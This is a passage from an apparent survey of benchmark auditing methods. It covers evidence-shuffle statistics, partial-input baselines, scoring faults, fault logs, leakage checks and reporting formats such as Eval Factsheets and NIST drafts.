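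Some faults affect only the shuffled run. The auditor can look for them by running the shuffle code with each item assigned its own evidence. If the reader's answers are repeatable, the accuracy should exactly match that of the original run.

### Unreadable, truncated and failed replies

Suppose a reader ignores its evidence and answers 80% of questions correctly whatever evidence it receives. Mismatched evidence makes it add a comment before its answer, and the program can't extract the answer from 30% of those replies. If these replies count as wrong and are equally common among right and wrong answers, the measured accuracy with shuffled evidence falls to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. ΔEvi is then 0.24, although the reader never changed an answer.

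Excluding the unreadable replies would correctly give a ΔEvi of zero here. But if those replies were mostly on items the reader would have got wrong, excluding them would hide a real loss of accuracy, so the auditor should report ΔEvi with and without them.

The rule for scoring unreadable replies can change a model's score a great deal. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, rescored the same saved replies to MMAD, a benchmark about industrial defects, under different rules. MMAD's official program replaces an unreadable reply with the option whose spelling is most similar, so "The object is a nail" becomes "Yes", for instance. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies counted as wrong. The rule made no difference for three other models, which always replied with a clear option letter.

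Neither rule was accurate. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the replies that lacked a clear letter, without showing them the correct answers. The model chose an option in only 23% of these replies, but the official rule marked 72% as correct. In 17%, the model gave the correct answer in words, but the stricter rule marked it wrong. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmark results include the share of replies without a clear letter and the scores under at least two rules.

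High parseability doesn't guarantee that the program reads the right answer. For one reasoning model, the program found an option letter in every reply, so the model would pass the 0.95 threshold in G1, but its accuracy changed by 9.5 points depending on which letter in its reasoning the program used.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They tested ten models and checked each benchmark for 15 kinds of fault, such as unsuitable prompts, wrong labels and inconsistent scoring. Every benchmark had at least two kinds of fault, and the total across all eight was 34 out of a possible 120.

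Some of the effects were enormous:

- One benchmark stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 began its reasoning with a line break before it gave an answer, so its replies were empty. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.
- Another benchmark limited replies to five tokens, below the minimum of 16 that GPT-5.4's provider accepted. Every request failed, and the program scored the error messages as answers. GPT-5.4 got 0.3% from letters that happened to match, and 81.4% once the limit was 16.
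- On a third, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, and because the program excluded the rest, it reported a score of 100%. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%.

Two benchmarks scored the same kind of vulnerability assessment in opposite directions. One reported the average error, where lower is better, and the other converted that error to a percentage, where higher is better. Subtracting in the usual order would give ΔEvi the wrong sign on the first benchmark.

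Berriche and colleagues studied benchmarks rather than audits of them, and they had to make some debatable choices to standardise the scoring. But an evidence shuffle uses the same kind of code to build prompts and read replies, so it could have the same faults. Berriche and colleagues recommend saving the raw replies so that researchers can apply a new scoring rule without running the models again.

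A very small p-value does not rule out a fault in the audit's code. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) compared how well two models wrote software tests that catch deliberately inserted bugs. The difference in the first analysis had p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, but nearly all of it came from a limit on output length that cut off one model's longer replies without warning. After the correction, that experiment no longer supported a difference between the models.

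Automatic checks missed the fault, but a review of the finished analysis caught it. In a second experiment, replies hit the length limit three more times, and the repaired program detected and recorded each case. If mismatched evidence makes a reader write more, a length limit could similarly create a large ΔEvi, so the audit should count truncated replies and failed requests in each run.

### Changed text with the same information

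A prompt can change completely and still contain the information that the researcher meant to remove. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) tested whether a language model that cleans up code recovered from a compiled program uses the links between mentions of the same variable. Asjad tried to destroy the links by swapping the variable names, but the swapping code gave every mention of a variable the same new name, so all the links survived. A full draft of the paper reported a result from this test.

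The corrected version chose a new name at random for each mention, which left 28.4% of the links intact, slightly fewer than the 32.4% expected by chance. Asjad recommends that every ablation include a *manipulation check*, which measures how much of the target information the ablation removed. The check in this case took about forty lines of code. For an evidence shuffle, the equivalent is to check by hand for new passages that still support the original label.

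The same project had faults that affected only one side of a comparison. The model's instructions were to give functions descriptive names and add comments. The program that put the code back together couldn't handle the new names or some of the comments, so the success rate of the model's version seemed about 20 points lower than the original's. After the repairs, 75 of the model's 125 programs passed their tests, compared with 77 for the original. Asjad found the problem by asking whether a 20-point loss was plausible.

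Publishing an analysis plan in advance or rerunning the program doesn't catch a mistaken comparison, because both repeat it. Asjad credits outside readers of a nearly finished draft with catching an ablation that removed nothing.

### A log of faults and repairs

Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a record of every fault they found, including those they repaired. Otherwise, people can't tell whether the auditors looked for faults. Each entry has eight fields, filled in here for the ToxiGen fault.

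| Field | ToxiGen example |
|---|---|
| 1. Identifier and class | F3c, a scorer fault |
| 2. Date and method of discovery | After 19 April 2026, by inspecting log-probabilities |
| 3. Affected results | ToxiGen |
| 4. Symptom in the reported numbers | Format and semantic edits had exactly zero effect |
| 5. Origin | Introduced during a repair |
| 6. Fix, and a test that fails on the old code | Look up the two target words directly; test written |
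| 7. Main result before and after | A ratio of 20 by the formula; after all repairs, 8.17 for Qwen and 11.22 for Mistral |
| 8. Remaining status | Fixed |

The log should also state how many faults the team found, how many they introduced during repairs, and which remain. Li and colleagues consider an entry useless for an audit unless it gives the symptom and the results before and after the fix, because readers otherwise can't tell what the wrong number was or how much it changed. Yet the log in their paper shortens or omits these details for most faults and leaves the full version to a later release. It also mentions three unfixed faults but lists only two.

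A log can contain only the faults that someone noticed. Degtiarev and colleagues, for example, had to notice that their program had filled in answers from MMStar's answer key before they could report it.

### Controls that were only prepared

A list of controls can make an audit look more thorough than it was. Zhang and Lu (2026) avoid this in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, which describes SpaceConflict, a benchmark of spatial claims about images and videos. In an appendix, they state what they did for each shortcut control on three of the benchmark's four levels.

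| Control | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the text alone | Run | Accuracy 0.5, equal to chance |
| Restate claims in an equivalent inverted form | Run | No failures in 13,474 cases |
| Check that paired claims have identical images or video | Checked without a model | Passed |
| Shuffle the media, shuffle video frames, or show the wrong view | Files prepared | No model scores |

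The text-only result suggests that the wording doesn't reveal the label. But the control most like an evidence shuffle, in which claims are paired with the wrong media, has no result in this table. If Zhang and Lu had only listed all the controls, readers could easily have assumed that the benchmark had passed that one too.

They make a similar distinction for the fourth level, where a model has to work out how a described change would affect a scene. Some items have labels stating whether the answer depends on the scene, the change or both. The team used rules to assign these labels when it built the items, so the labels don't show what happens when a model is missing part of the input.

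An audit packet can use the same categories. For each control, the packet should state whether the auditor ran it with a model, checked only the files, or prepared it without running it. It should give a score only where a model produced one.

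## Several statistics compared with one pass-fail baseline

The simplest audit for shortcuts is a single baseline with a threshold. A team might, for example, reject any dataset on which a query-only model beats the most common label by more than ten points. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao wants auditors to report a metadata screen, an evidence shuffle and reruns with stronger readers together. The case for this extra work has three premises:

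1. A partial-input baseline tests for only one kind of defect.
2. How well metadata predicts the labels and how much the score depends on the evidence can vary separately.
3. A different reader can reverse the result.

If these claims are true, no single score can show whether a benchmark is sound. But the evidence for them is uneven, and they don't imply that the four parts of the packet are enough.

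### What a partial-input baseline misses

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets that pass a hypothesis-only baseline check even though a trivial pattern solves both. For the first, they copied every SNLI item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with each label, so a model that sees only hypotheses can't exceed one-third accuracy. A model that also sees the premises can get every item right by reading the label there.

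A premise-only baseline would catch this, so the second dataset splits the clue in two. Each premise gets one code word (A, C or E) and each hypothesis gets another (B, D or F). The two together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
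| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. One version keeps SNLI's sentences next to the code words, so a hypothesis-only model could still use the ordinary clues in them. A more extreme version contains only the nine combinations, where both partial-input baselines stay at chance.

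Constructed datasets show what is possible, so Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. Their BERT-based classifier scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. That 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors and a quarter of the gain from adding the whole premise.

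One item that needed the noun has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise that ends in "camera". The correct label is contradiction because the boy in the premise is smiling. The word "camera" alone doesn't establish that, but children facing a camera in SNLI's captions tend to be smiling. The other published example is less convincing. Its hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys" and the noun is "train", from a premise about a toy train. That noun is relevant evidence, so some of the 4.5 points may come from legitimate use of the premise.

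Feng and colleagues also cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose builders selected wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, solved it easily. This shows that defeating partial-input baselines is a poor guarantee of difficulty, though it doesn't prove that BERT used a shortcut.

### Where the other two premises are thin

SciBERT's results showed that SNLI's labels can be partly predicted without the premise, but that the premise is still needed to predict them well. The ten-point rule would have rejected SNLI without revealing that models use the premise.

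A current model gives similarly conflicting results on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 of the claims, using the same prompt throughout. The model scored 81.0% from the claim alone, 87.3% with the annotated evidence, and 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. The claim-only score makes the evidence seem unimportant, yet replacing the annotated evidence with the keyword-search passages lowered the score by 49 points. The sample is small, however. The annotated evidence improved on the claim-only score by four claims, and even if no other result changed, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

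Latent coupling (a moderate MPDS but a ΔEvi of zero) has much less support. Shao found it only in a dataset built to have it. The paper's text also gives MPDS values only for synthetic tasks, so support for the second premise on natural benchmarks comes mostly from query-only baselines.

The main evidence that changing the reader can reverse a result again comes from a single dataset, SNLI, and the weak reader could hardly compare two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger add some support. RoBERTa mostly followed their edited premises, while a bag-of-words model that also saw both sentences got only 16% of the edited SNLI items right. But they had picked items that simple models could solve before the edit, which made a low score likely.

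Among current models, the choice of reader model may change the size of an effect more often than its direction. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave language models 300 claims paired with evidence from other claims, so the models should have declined to give a verdict. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. The larger model gave about half as many unsupported verdicts, but both models declined in the great majority of cases. The official label matched 27 of the smaller model's 43 verdicts and 17 of the larger model's 21, so those verdicts may have come from prior knowledge.

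### Two broken datasets in the audit packet

The two datasets by Feng and colleagues are a good test of Shao's packet because both are worthless as tests of inference. The values below follow from how the datasets work and assume that each reader has learned everything it can. For the second dataset, they apply to the version that contains only code words.

| Measure | Label as premise | Code words |
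|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with both parts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy from the premise | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| MPDS, using fields from the hypothesis | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ΔEvi, logistic regression | 0.67 | 0 |
| ΔEvi, reader that can combine both parts | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first dataset, a random donor contains the right label word a third of the time, so Acc_shuf is 0.33 and ΔEvi is 0.67. That is about as high as BERT's result on FEVER, the positive control. If the auditor excludes donors with identical evidence, every new premise contains a wrong label word and ΔEvi rises to 1.00.

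Only the premise-only ablation reliably exposes the fault. The metadata screen could find it, but only with the right field. Premise length in characters would predict every label, because "Neutral", "Entailment" and "Contradiction" have 7, 10 and 13 letters, but premise length in words would predict none.

Something similar happens in real fact-checking data. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) trained models on claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, with the top ten Google results for each claim as evidence. On PolitiFact, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.282 with the claim alone, 0.359 with the evidence alone, and 0.292 with both. On Snopes, the three scores were nearly equal. A model that ignores the claim can't be checking it, because the same search results might come up for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". Yet shuffling the evidence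 would lower such a model's accuracy and give a positive ΔEvi.

Search results can contain the answer because fact-checkers publish their verdicts. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, discuss the claim that half a million sharks could die to make a COVID-19 vaccine. Before anyone checked the claim, nobody would have written that vaccine production does *not* kill sharks. Afterwards, a search finds articles debunking it. They found that models trained on PolitiFact and Snopes claims from the same collection relied on such leaked evidence. None of the ten datasets of real-world false claims they surveyed had evidence that was both free of leaks and sufficient to refute the claims.

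The code words are worse, because no part of the packet exposes them. Both ablations are at chance, and ΔEvi is high. The logistic regression gives zero because it can't combine the two words, so the auditor tries a stronger reader and gets 0.67. SNLI produced the same sequence of results, except that many of its labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. An auditor who compared the two packets would conclude that the benchmark with the code words is better.

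Choosing donors with the same label doesn't help either. It would expose the label-as-premise dataset, where accuracy would stay at 1.00, but if the hypothesis contains B, premises from other entailment items contain A, C or E, which combine with B to give three different labels. A metadata predictor would succeed if its schema listed the first word of each part and it could combine the two fields, but an auditor would have little reason to try that unless they already suspected the pattern.

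Real datasets can contain clues that require both parts of an item, although these clues aren't code words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied MNLI, a multi-genre inference dataset. Among training items where every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, 2,158 were labelled entailment and only 261 were not. A reader that answers "entailment" exactly when all the words match would be right on 89% of these items. After a shuffle, the words would almost never match, so the reader could be right on at most the 261 exceptions, and ΔEvi would be at least 0.78.

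McCoy and colleagues tested whether models used this rule by writing items where it fails, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on these items, where guessing would score 50%. BERT got 39% right for one sentence pattern but none when the subject and object were swapped. This test works where a random shuffle doesn't, but someone has to guess the pattern first. Editing premises by hand, as Srikanth and Rudinger did, requires less guesswork.

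### Only near-zero results get a second look

Shao turns the statistics into a decision rule:

- If ΔEvi is near zero with a simple reader, rerun the shuffle with stronger readers.
- If it stays near zero, put the benchmark in a warning region.
- If it is consistently positive, reject the hypothesis that the evidence makes no difference to these readers.

The paper's four-step list also requires the input ablations only for near-zero cases. On the label-as-premise dataset, the logistic regression gives 0.67, so the auditor doesn't have to run the premise-only ablation, the one measurement sure to expose the fault.

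FEVER is a practical example of the same gap. Its first ΔEvi was 0.13, so the rule required no further work. Shao ran four transformers anyway but reports no claim-only or evidence-only accuracy for FEVER. The readers abstained on nearly every shuffled item, so those two scores would help show how much of the positive result came from detecting a mismatch.

The rule makes sense for the narrow question of whether the evidence ever matters. But people usually consult an audit to find out whether a benchmark measures the intended ability, and for them a misleading positive is at least as harmful as a misleading zero. At the end of the paper, Shao does ask every auditor to report a stronger-reader rerun, not only in near-zero cases. Also running both ablations on every dataset would solve much of the remaining problem, though it would require two more readers. When ΔEvi is positive, auditors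 should also test with edited evidence, at least on a small sample.

### What pass-fail checks do well

A table of statistics doesn't settle whether a benchmark should be released. An auditor can also make the benchmark look better by emphasising the highest ΔEvi, the most favourable version of MPDS, or the reader that did best. A fixed threshold forces a decision, and a program can apply it whenever the data change.

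Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, use such checks for a collection of public datasets about loan defaults and bankruptcies. Eight automatic checks look for information that gives away the outcome. Five of them have numerical thresholds:

| Check | A dataset fails if |
|---|---|
| Single column | One numerical column predicts the outcome with an AUC outside 0.05–0.95 |
| Row order | Position in the file has a correlation of 0.1 or more with the outcome |
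| Divisibility | Whether a number is a multiple of 6, 10 or 12 predicts the outcome with an AUC of 0.65 or more |
| Missing values | Whether a value is missing gives an AUC at least 0.30 away from 0.5 |
| Pure category | A category with 30 or more rows has at least 90% defaults and half of all defaults |

The remaining checks look for columns recorded after the outcome, columns that identify individual rows, and suspicious patterns in the raw file. The last of these only produces a warning. For every check, the team wrote a test that recreates the original leak and confirms that the check detects it, and a harmless case that must pass. Shao has one positive control for the whole audit, so PaMIR is more thorough in this respect.

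PaMIR admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven, three over licences or competition rules and four because of the data. Of those four, two had a column that revealed the label, one had labels generated by a rule, and one had columns that somebody had shuffled independently, which destroyed any signal. The dataset with rule-generated labels, HMEQ, was still part of a large comparison of credit models in 2026. BeyondArena, another benchmark, dropped it that September after finding that formatting and missing values separated the two classes.

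An earlier version of PaMIR shows how a simple threshold can fail. It removed any column that predicted the outcome with an AUC above 0.95. In loan records from the lender Bondora, 31 columns contained information from after the lending decision, and this rule caught only one. It missed the others because, as with the code words, it tested each one separately. Together, those 30 columns predicted the outcome perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 legitimate columns.

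Liashkov and colleagues now ask whether the lender could have known each column's value when the application arrived. A person has to decide this, and the program then enforces the decision. A person also discovered the pattern behind the divisibility check. In one set of small-business loans, 3.6% of loans whose length in months was a multiple of 12 defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest. Automatic checks are therefore good at keeping out known faults, but people still have to find new ones.

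PaMIR also withholds a model's average score unless the model produces valid results on every dataset. In one demonstration, a logistic regression averaged 0.7177 on six datasets. A version that crashed on the four with the most columns would have averaged 0.7294 on the other two, so failing would have improved its score. The whole team works for zypl.ai, which develops generators of synthetic credit data, but the PaMIR report doesn't evaluate those products.

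### Seven educational datasets

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, combine several statistics with fixed thresholds. They audited seven datasets that predict outcomes such as grades or dropping out, using 100 random divisions of each into training and test data. A dataset passes each check under these conditions:

- **Baseline:** A linear model beats always predicting the average in at least 90% of the divisions.
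- **Stability:** The model's error varies less between divisions than its average advantage over that baseline.
- **Permutation:** The model does significantly better than models trained on shuffled outcomes in at least 80% of the divisions tested.
- **New groups:** On a school, course or other group left out of training, the model keeps at least half of its R², the share of variation in the outcome that it explains. A negative R² is worse than predicting the average.

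| Dataset | Beats average | Beats shuffled outcomes | R², random division | R², new group | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.471 | 0.410 | 4 |
| Dropout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.651 | 0.527 | 4 |
| xAPI-Edu | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.614 | 0.484 | 4 |
| Entrance Exam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.438 | −0.060 | 3 |
| UCI Student | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.242 | −0.097 | 3 |
| Higher Ed | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.041 | −8.79 | 1 |
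| MM-TBA | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.067 | – | 0 |

The UCI Student dataset shows why one baseline isn't enough. It passes the first three checks easily, but a model trained at one of its two schools is useless at the other, and using a more complex model doesn't help.

The other failures are harder to interpret. Entrance Exam fails with the linear model, but two tree-based models reached an R² of 0.322 and 0.351 on new groups, more than half of the linear model's 0.438. Ma and Zhang use the linear model for the verdict because they want to flag risky data, and because otherwise people could keep trying complex models until one passed. That policy is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "fail" can't tell that a different model works.

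MM-TBA fails the last check because its release doesn't identify the teachers, so nobody knows how a model would do on new teachers. The check counts a missing result the same as a bad one.

Ma and Zhang write that their main conclusions survive changes of 20% in any threshold. The same three datasets would still be the only ones to pass every check, but lowering the baseline and permutation thresholds by 20% would raise Higher Ed from one pass to three. Ma and Zhang don't combine the checks into a single score because the right weights depend on the use, yet they label each dataset from "Fragile" to "Strong" by counting its passes, which weights every check equally.

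### Fixed rules and withheld verdicts

The three premises are reasons not to rely on one measurement, but they still allow a yes-or-no decision based on several. An auditor can publish all the statistics and still set in advance the result each one must meet. When Singh audited claims about compressed language models, he set the verdict formulas before calculating any claim's statistical power. Singh also published digital fingerprints of the input files so others can check that the files didn't change. For an evidence shuffle, the auditor would set the schema, the readers, the donor rule and the margin for "near zero" in advance.

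An audit can also use more than two verdicts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has four: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. For an inconclusive verdict, auditors must state whether the audit was incomplete or the statistics were too uncertain. Under this scheme, MM-TBA's result for new groups would be "not evaluated". Higher Ed's permutation result would probably be "inconclusive", because the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from 0.54 to 0.88, which includes the threshold of 0.80.

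An auditor who can withhold verdicts may do so too often. In the audit by Li and colleagues, for example, none of the ten results could be confirmatory. Readers may also mistake a withheld verdict for a mild pass. *Operational Identity* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for checking whether software follows its declared rules, and it gives an indeterminate system the same standing as one that nobody has examined. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by refusing access. A pass should be reported as "these tests found no fault" rather than "valid", because the code-word dataset would pass every test in Shao's packet.

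A rule set in advance can also be wrong. xAPI-Edu first failed the check on new groups, with an R² of −2.03, because the data included columns that identified the topic. A model trained without one topic had never seen that topic's column in use, so its predictions for the topic were meaningless. Removing these columns raised the R² to 0.484, and the dataset passed. Ma and Zhang report both values and explain the correction, so readers can judge whether it fixed a real fault or just made the dataset pass.

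## A complete audit report, worked through for SNLI

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two reports about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents repair software. The reports gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. The two teams had run the model with different programs, and the official program's version label had since changed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

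The table below lists what another team needs to rerun a benchmark audit. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao asks auditors to state the metadata schema, the number of shuffles and the reader family, along with the results of the four steps. Other fields come from other work. "Inferred" marks details that follow from how the calculations work, although no source asks for them in this form.

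| Field | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Release, split, number of items, label counts | Moghadasi and Ghaderi; label counts inferred |
| Metadata schema | Every field and how the auditor computed it | Shao; method of computing inferred |
| Metadata screen | MPDS, the two accuracies behind it, chance rate, predictor | Shao (MPDS); the rest inferred |
| Shuffle count | Number of shuffles per reader | Shao |
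| Shuffle design | Donor rule, treatment of repeated evidence, random seeds | Inferred |
| Reader family | Type of model, such as BERT | Shao |
| Reader settings | Exact version; training size and seed, or prompt and reply limit | Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in part |
| Accuracies | Original accuracy, shuffled accuracy and ΔEvi for each reader | Gat and colleagues |
| Input ablations | Query-only and evidence-only accuracy, for each label | Shao, for near-zero results; labels inferred |
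| Controls | Positive control and edited evidence, each marked as run or only prepared | Brilli and Georgila; Zhang and Lu |
| Uncertainty | Paired interval over items; spread between shuffles | Miller; Shao |
| Code checks | Share of inputs changed, share of readable replies, fault log | Li and colleagues |
| Item-level results | Every prediction, with and without shuffling | Berriche and colleagues, in part |
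| Decision rule | Margin for "near zero", and when the auditor set it | Tomek and colleagues |
| Code and cost | Program version; computing time or price | Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in part |

### The SNLI audit, field by field

Shao's SNLI results fill in the same table as follows.

| Field | What the paper gives for SNLI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The name and a citation | Partly reported |
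| Metadata schema | No list of fields | Missing |
| Metadata screen | No MPDS or accuracy in the text | Missing |
| Shuffle count | 8, and 50 in a rerun of BERT | Reported |
| Shuffle design | "Premise-level shuffles"; no donor rule or seeds | Partly reported |
| Reader family | Logistic regression and four transformers | Reported |
| Reader settings | No checkpoints, training size or training seeds | Missing |
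| Accuracies | ΔEvi only | Partly reported |
| Input ablations | SciBERT with each sentence alone; no scores by label | Partly reported |
| Controls | FEVER as a positive control; no edited premises | Partly reported |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation between shuffles; no interval over items | Partly reported |
| Code checks | A check that the ± figures are standard deviations | Partly reported |
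| Item-level results | None | Missing |
| Decision rule | The order of the steps; no number for "near zero" | Partly reported |
| Code and cost | No link to code; a remark that the budget was limited | Missing |

Two of the 15 fields are complete, eight are partly complete and five are missing. The SNLI results include two of the three details that Shao asks other auditors to state, but not the schema.

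A second team could still confirm the main finding, because accuracy would very probably fall a lot if they fine-tuned almost any version of BERT on SNLI and then swapped the premises. Reproducing the size of the fall is harder.

The team could partly work out the number of test items. Shao gives 2,000 for FEVER and no number for SNLI. But SciBERT's two ablation scores on SNLI, 0.5975 and 0.3365, correspond to exactly 1,195 and 673 correct answers out of 2,000. If the test set had been much larger, two four-decimal scores would both match whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,000 only about one time in 25. So the audit probably used 2,000 SNLI items as well, but which ones is unknown.

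Training size matters more. Shao used 2,000 training items for reconstructed HotpotQA. If the SNLI readers also had only 2,000, they trained on a tiny part of the corpus, which might help explain why SciBERT did worse on the hypotheses alone than Gururangan and colleagues' simpler classifier. A team that trained BERT on all of SNLI could get a different ΔEvi without making a mistake.

Suppose the second team's BERT gives a ΔEvi of 0.34, which is 0.027 below Shao's 0.367. SciBERT's two runs on FEVER differed by 0.024, so the seed alone might explain the difference. A different checkpoint or sample of items might also explain it. Readers can't choose between these explanations because the published figures include neither an interval over items nor the original accuracies.

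The team would have to invent the schema almost from scratch, because SNLI items have no natural equivalent of HotpotQA's question types. One team might use the hypothesis's length and negation words, while another might count the words that the premise and hypothesis share. It's also unclear what Shao varied on SNLI in the test that changed the mix of answer types, since SNLI has no answers apart from its labels.

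"Premise-level shuffles" is ambiguous, but this matters less. It could mean that each hypothesis gets a premise from a random item, or that all the hypotheses written for one caption move together to the same new caption. The average ΔEvi should be nearly the same either way, but the second method would probably give a larger spread between shuffles, because results for hypotheses that share a premise would tend to vary together.

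### What twelve benchmark papers leave out

Such gaps are common in papers that introduce benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight about AI agents and four about older, static benchmarks such as MMLU. They scored each paper on five fields, giving 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if it was complete. A paper's score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

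| Field | What a paper has to state | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Program around the model, its tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | How many tasks failed for each reason | 0.31 | 0.62 |
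| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money its runs used, though AgentBench gave a rough number of calls to the model. None identified its software environment by a digest, a code computed from the contents of the files. Several gave a label instead, which the owner can later attach to different software. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. Every zero within these scores was for an omission, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no paper that misstated what it had done.

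They suggest that the harness field lowers the agent benchmarks' average, since the static benchmarks don't have that field. But in their own data the harness average is 0.44, above the overall 0.38, so leaving the field out would lower the agent average to 0.36.

The scoring is also uneven. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both stated that models always chose the most likely next word and had one attempt per task, and both omitted the software that ran the open models. Yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for inference settings and AgentBench got 1. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used for training, but SWE-bench got zero for reporting the same kind of information. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59.

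One person did all the scoring, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second scorer would change a few scores. Such changes would affect the averages more than the finding that costs and digests are missing. The averages also can't represent the whole field, because the twelve papers were chosen for being well known.

### Where an audit would fit in existing formats

Several groups have proposed standard forms for documenting evaluations. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to having a place for audit results. It has 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, about who made an evaluation, what it measures, how its data are organised, how it works and how reliable it is. The reliability part covers baselines, known limitations and "confound controls", such as ablations and pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. An SNLI auditor could enter the hypothesis-only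 score and ΔEvi there.

The completed examples show how little such an entry might contain. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the entry on robustness mentions minimal pairs and multiple test cases per problem but gives no results. The entry for size is blank, although the number of problems, 164, appears under limitations. Readers could rerun the audit only if the factsheet linked to the full audit report.

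*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similarly named format that describes a model instead of a benchmark. Each card lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and the score, metric and prompting method for every benchmark, with space for safety results and outside risk assessments. An audit of SNLI would apply to every model with an SNLI score, so it would have to be repeated on each model's card. It would fit better in a BenchmarkCard, a separate document about each benchmark that Dhar and colleagues suggest linking to.

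Filling in a card can reveal gaps. On the example card for the language model Qwen3-4B-Base, six of the eleven capability scores have no metric, and the section on safety evaluations is empty.

A third format, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), avoids manual forms where possible. Its system collects information about benchmarks, models and test runs from existing databases, and shows readers which fields are missing. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the limit on reply length or the sampling temperature. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the format specifies.

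Some of those settings may be in papers or appendices that the databases don't cover, so the 96.5% is probably higher than the share of results whose settings nobody published.

Evaluation Cards attach known risks of a benchmark to the scores that models get on it. An audit finding would be useful there too, because someone looking up a model's SNLI score would then see that the hypotheses leak the labels. The format also has a field for a link to a plan published in advance, where an auditor could put the decision rule, but that field was empty for every benchmark in the collection.

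The US standards agency NIST offers guidance instead of a form. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft numbered AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version may have a different number, since the draft that accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is called SP 2400-801.

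In AI 800-3, a separate publication on uncertainty, NIST used generalised linear mixed models to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that the mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. An auditor could use such a model to estimate how much of the variation in accuracy comes from items, shuffles and training seeds.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes, built on the January draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that, before choosing a benchmark, they record what it is claimed to measure and how accurate that claim is, look at test items by hand, and consider whether models may have trained on them. A published audit would be direct evidence for this step. *Best Practice* also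 recommends that evaluators who adjust their procedure between runs document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, much as Li and colleagues ask for in their fault log.

### Records that a program can read

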